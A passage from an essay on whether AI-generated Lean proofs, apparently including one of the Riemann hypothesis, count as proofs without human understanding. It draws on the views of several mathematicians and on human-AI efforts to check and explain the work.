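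This is a good account of what many mathematicians want from a proof. Chu (2026) reports in *Following the "mathocalypse," mathematicians consider the future* that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, likewise told a panel at MIT that mathematics needs human understanding to be important. But a definition of proof that requires human insight reveals no limit on machines. By that definition, an AI could settle every open question in mathematics and still have proved nothing until people understood its work. The same Lean code might also come to count as a proof later, once someone had explained it well. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that the explanation would then be the proof, and the code only evidence that the theorem is true.

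Even so, knowing that the theorem is true is valuable. Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability in support of science, and a formal proof provides both, whether or not anyone finds it illuminating. Aaronson noted on the day of the announcement that OpenAI and others had retracted several AI results that lacked Lean proofs, but none that had them. Idrissi would be glad to know the answer if an AI settled a question about his field, but he wouldn't regard the work as finished until he understood why the answer was true.

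In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao argues that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion". This covers explaining, checking and publishing results, and finding each theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers the last of these the most valuable.

This work has begun, much of it with AI. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account of the Riemann proof that marks the steps accepted without verification. A public project of about 90 people and their coding agents examined a rival proof, a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

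People will have understood the new proof when they can explain it without the software and use its ideas on other problems. The ability account applies the same standard to Claude. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026), written after the October release, gives a partly practical reason for wanting people to reach that understanding. Mathematicians who understood the ideas in those papers could do new things with them, although AI might eventually do that too. Aaronson expects people to take years to reconstruct the Riemann proof.
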